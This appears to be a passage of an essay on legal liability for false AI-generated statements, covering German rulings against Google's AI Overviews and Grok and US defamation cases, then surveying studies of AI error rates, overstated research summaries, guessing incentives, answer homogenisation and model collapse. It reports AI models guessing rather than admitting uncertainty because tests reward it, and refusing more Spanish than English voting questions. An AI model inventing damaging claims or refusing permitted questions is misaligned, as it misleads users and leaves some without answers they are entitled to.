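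The judges thought users would give the account's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts, and did not accept that users discount them because an AI writes them. They found that the operator had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The claim about funding was damaging in context, so the burden of proof fell on xAI. xAI had submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as untrue. The order is only a few paragraphs long. It is a weak precedent because it was interim, the court issued it without a hearing, and nobody had argued the other side.

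Two weeks earlier, on 10 September 2025, a Frankfurt court had come close to the same position. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court accepted that an incorrect AI overview, the generated summary that Google shows above its search results, could in principle be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary in question was not false.

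The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 is much more thorough. When users typed the name of a publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, users who accepted the suggestion got an overview that began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It also linked two related publishers to companies they had no connection with, and said the publishers lured customers into subscriptions. The top source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

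Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information. LG München I held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the system and was responsible for its output. The court therefore denied Google the hosting exemption, much as the 2024 paper had predicted for search engines with a built-in language model.

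Google also relied on the autocomplete ruling, under which it would have had to act only after notice. The Munich judges distinguished the two functions because autocomplete proposes a question, while an overview gives an answer. The BGH had also wanted to protect search engines because nobody can navigate the internet without them, but people can manage without overviews because the list of links is still there. Google could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting their authors.

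The court was more cautious about notice than headlines about direct liability suggest. It said that one might consider a duty to check only after someone has pointed out a possible violation, but it did not decide the question because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Eight days after their first complaint, a search still produced a similar text. The court rejected Google's argument that it had to respond only to obvious violations, because that would have left the publishers with nobody to sue over a less obvious falsehood, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims.

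Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied with a rule from press law. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

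The ruling also bears on the objections to a truth duty. The court classified the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects strongly, but prohibited it because it rested on false facts. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. *Truthful AI* similarly argues that a society can restrict a machine's speech more readily than a person's. The court did not have to establish the whole truth about the publishers' business, because Google had to show that any seriously damaging claim was true, and anonymous customer reviews did not suffice.

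It is uncertain how long the judgment will stand. The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case concerned specific and narrow errors.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* describes this as the opposite conclusion, though in a different context. The law firm commentary in SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) is more careful and seems more accurate. The perfume maker had sued under trademark law, so the court had to decide whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. It found that Google had not,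 partly because the overviews stayed close to the search results and linked a source for each statement.

Together, the rulings give providers a reason to keep generated answers close to their sources. Doing so would reduce invented facts and misreported sources, two of the defects on the careless speech list. It would do little to stop the most common view from dominating, because a summary can be faithful to its sources even when they all take the same side.

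### A different approach in the United States

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist knew of OpenAI's warnings about errors and soon learned that the claim was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage.

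Warnings can therefore work against the people they are meant to protect. A notice like the one the Italian authority obtained from DeepSeek may make users slightly more careful, but it also gives the company a defence if someone sues. The Munich court gave much less weight to what users supposedly know. It did mention that the overview itself contained no hint of unreliability, so a provider could add one to test whether that would change the outcome.

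American courts have not ruled out liability for false AI output. In July 2026 a judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with *Starbuck v. Google*, a defamation suit over false statements that Google's AI generated about him.

### Who can sue

In their 2024 paper, Wachter and colleagues feared that claimants could hardly ever prove fault, causation and damage. The German cases partly ease this concern, because a claimant seeking an injunction under German law does not need to prove fault, and the publishers did not have to quantify their losses. But the remedy is narrow. LG München I prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about one company and seven about the other, and did not order it to make its overviews more accurate in general.

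In nearly all of these lawsuits over false answers, the disputed text was about the person or organisation that sued. The exception is the Frankfurt case, in which doctors sued over an overview that explained a surgical procedure, but they too alleged harm to themselves, claiming that Google had unlawfully obstructed them. In the Munich case, the publishers lost on one point because the disputed statement did too little damage to their reputation. The overview had also said that they worked with a debt collection agency, and the court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. That claim failed because the publishers had not shown that the statement was false.

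Suppose a Google overview told the owner of a small firm that data protection law always requires explicit consent, a claim ChatGPT made in 2023. Much of what the Munich court held against Google could apply. The answer would be Google's own, it would make sense without the links, and Google could have checked it against the regulation. But the owner could not bring the claim that the publishers brought, because the statement is about a law, and a law has no personality right.

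## Studies since 2024 of inaccurate answers and their effect on shared knowledge

Since the owner of that small firm has no claim, it matters how many people are in the same position. In 2024 Wachter and colleagues had little evidence beyond single examples, such as ChatGPT's summary of EU data protection law. Researchers have since counted errors in many thousands of answers. A few have tried to measure whether models narrow the range of claims in circulation, which is much harder to show.

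### Overstated findings in summaries of research

Research on summaries of scientific papers comes closest to measuring careless speech. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than its source. A summary could do this by dropping the limits on whom a finding applied to, restating a past result as a present-tense rule, or turning a finding into advice.

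In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omits the doses and the 26-week period and adds a claim about safety, but a doctor in a hurry would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

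Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 46 of DeepSeek's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the count to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 31 to 24 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. Specialists who summarise studies for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch did not exaggerate significantly either. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries.

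The test is strict enough to penalize a model for changing "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence would have justified the wider claim. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. Still, they found at scale the small distortions that the 2024 paper could only illustrate. Most of these distortions go in the same direction, and they appear in text that people read instead of the original.

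### Wrong answers about news and voting

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of AI assistants' answers about the news. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

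Bad or missing sources are among the seven defects of careless speech, so 45% is a fair measure of it. The 20% figure is probably a better measure of how often a reader might come away with a false belief. The graders worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study, from February 2025, and this one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

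Accuracy is easier to measure for election rules, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using voters' questions as worded in Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

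According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version.

The products also refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A duty that applied only to false statements would not cover these cases.

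The error rate depends heavily on the test. Across all the nonprofit's questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. A few months earlier, the company Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two tests used different questions and products, and their graders presumably defined errors differently, so the lower rate is poor evidence that chatbots have improved.

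A Washington Post test bears more directly on the slow harm. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The mistakes often came from inaccurate websites apparently produced with AI. Wachter and colleagues expected models' errors to return to them through training data, but here the errors seem to have returned sooner, through search.

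### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues explained why models invent facts. They showed that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none, because many facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

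Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is right with probability p then scores p points on average by guessing and none by saying that it doesn't know, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues suggested that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from a guess becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model does better to decline unless it is more than 75% sure.

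This supports the 2024 paper's claim about incentives. Wachter and colleagues, however, blamed human raters who like assertive answers, while Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of the tests on which companies compete. Companies can change both how answers are rated and how tests are scored.

Kalai and colleagues undercut the claim that careless speech is inevitable by design, at least for invented facts. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know". Few people would want such a program, but a provider can evidently choose how much confidence to require before its model gives an answer. The argument does not cover one-sided answers, because a model's estimate of its own confidence can be accurate even when it presents only one school of thought. It also does not cover misconceptions that a model repeats from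 its source documents, which an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala does not count as hallucinations, as *Innovation* (2026) explains.

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and business. The test deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that even the best scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. A year later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a best score of 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

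The firm also calculates a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at under 30%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. In late 2026 two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, was still at 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

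A model that gets more questions right does not necessarily get fewer wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the late 2026 results, with 68% of questions right, but its overall score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The questions are deliberately hard and test what a model has memorised, so 22% is not the share of false answers in ordinary use. But such different error rates among leading products suggest that the technology does not dictate them.

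### Similarity between answers

Homogenisation is harder to measure than errors. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, most of them tied to one of 12 countries, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured how varied the claims were using Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species. It is calculated as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. A model that made 100 different claims equally often would score 100, and it would score lower if it made a few of those claims more often than the rest.

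Diversity rose over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, contrary to what the 2024 paper would suggest. Every model was still less diverse than a plain web search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top Google results (up to 40 pages per topic). Giving the models web pages to draw on raised their scores.

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for the other three there was no significant difference. This comparison comes closest to the 2024 concern about people whose history is poorly recorded in the training data, although all the prompts were in English.

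The measure counts false claims as much as true ones, so a model could raise its score by inventing things. That may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, though Wright and colleagues suspect the reason is that large models memorise more. Another limitation is that hardly anyone reads 40 search results.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported more worrying results in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They then scored how similar the replies were, with a score near 1 meaning that two texts had nearly the same meaning. In 79% of cases, replies from the same model averaged above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

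Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of randomly paired replies, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike whatever ideas they contain. Even pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In the critics' own test, 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of replies. People might do much the same, but nobody had collected human replies for comparison. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

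This dispute is less relevant to careless speech than the work on factual claims, because slogans and metaphors have no right answer and fall outside the definition.

### Training on model output

Wachter and colleagues also expected language models to deteriorate as they trained on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in Nature. They trained a small language model on its predecessor's output and repeated this over several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the text turned into nonsense.

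Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers keep their old data. In a simple linear model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. If new output is added to the existing data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its initial value. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) adds that variety among the models also helps.

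Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that models train on older web pages as well as new model-written text. This is more realistic than assuming that the new text replaces the old, since the old web is still there, and a general collapse in model quality now looks unlikely. But their limit on error applies to the average, so it does not show what will happen to subjects or languages with few good pages, such as Scots.

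### What people end up believing

Models can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

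In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In Costello's experiments, the researchers knew which belief was wrong and told the model to correct it. The firm's owner has no false belief about consent until the chatbot supplies one, and nobody is there to notice the mistake. The experiments therefore don't refute the 2024 argument, but any estimate of the overall effect must also count people who leave a conversation better informed.

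Researchers have measured errors in chatbots' answers and similarity between answers, using measures that often disagree, but they have not measured or estimated a decline in what a society knows. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) warned of a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes, but its testers examined chatbots' answers, not voters' knowledge. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites evidence that visits to trusted news sites fell as chatbots spread, but this shows a change in reading habits and doesn't measure what readers know.

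To detect an erosion of shared knowledge, researchers would have to test what people know about ordinary subjects over several years, and compare those who rely on chatbots with similar people who don't. They would also need to know what the chatbot users would have done without one. The owner of the firm, for example, might have read the regulator's website, asked a relative, or never thought about consent.
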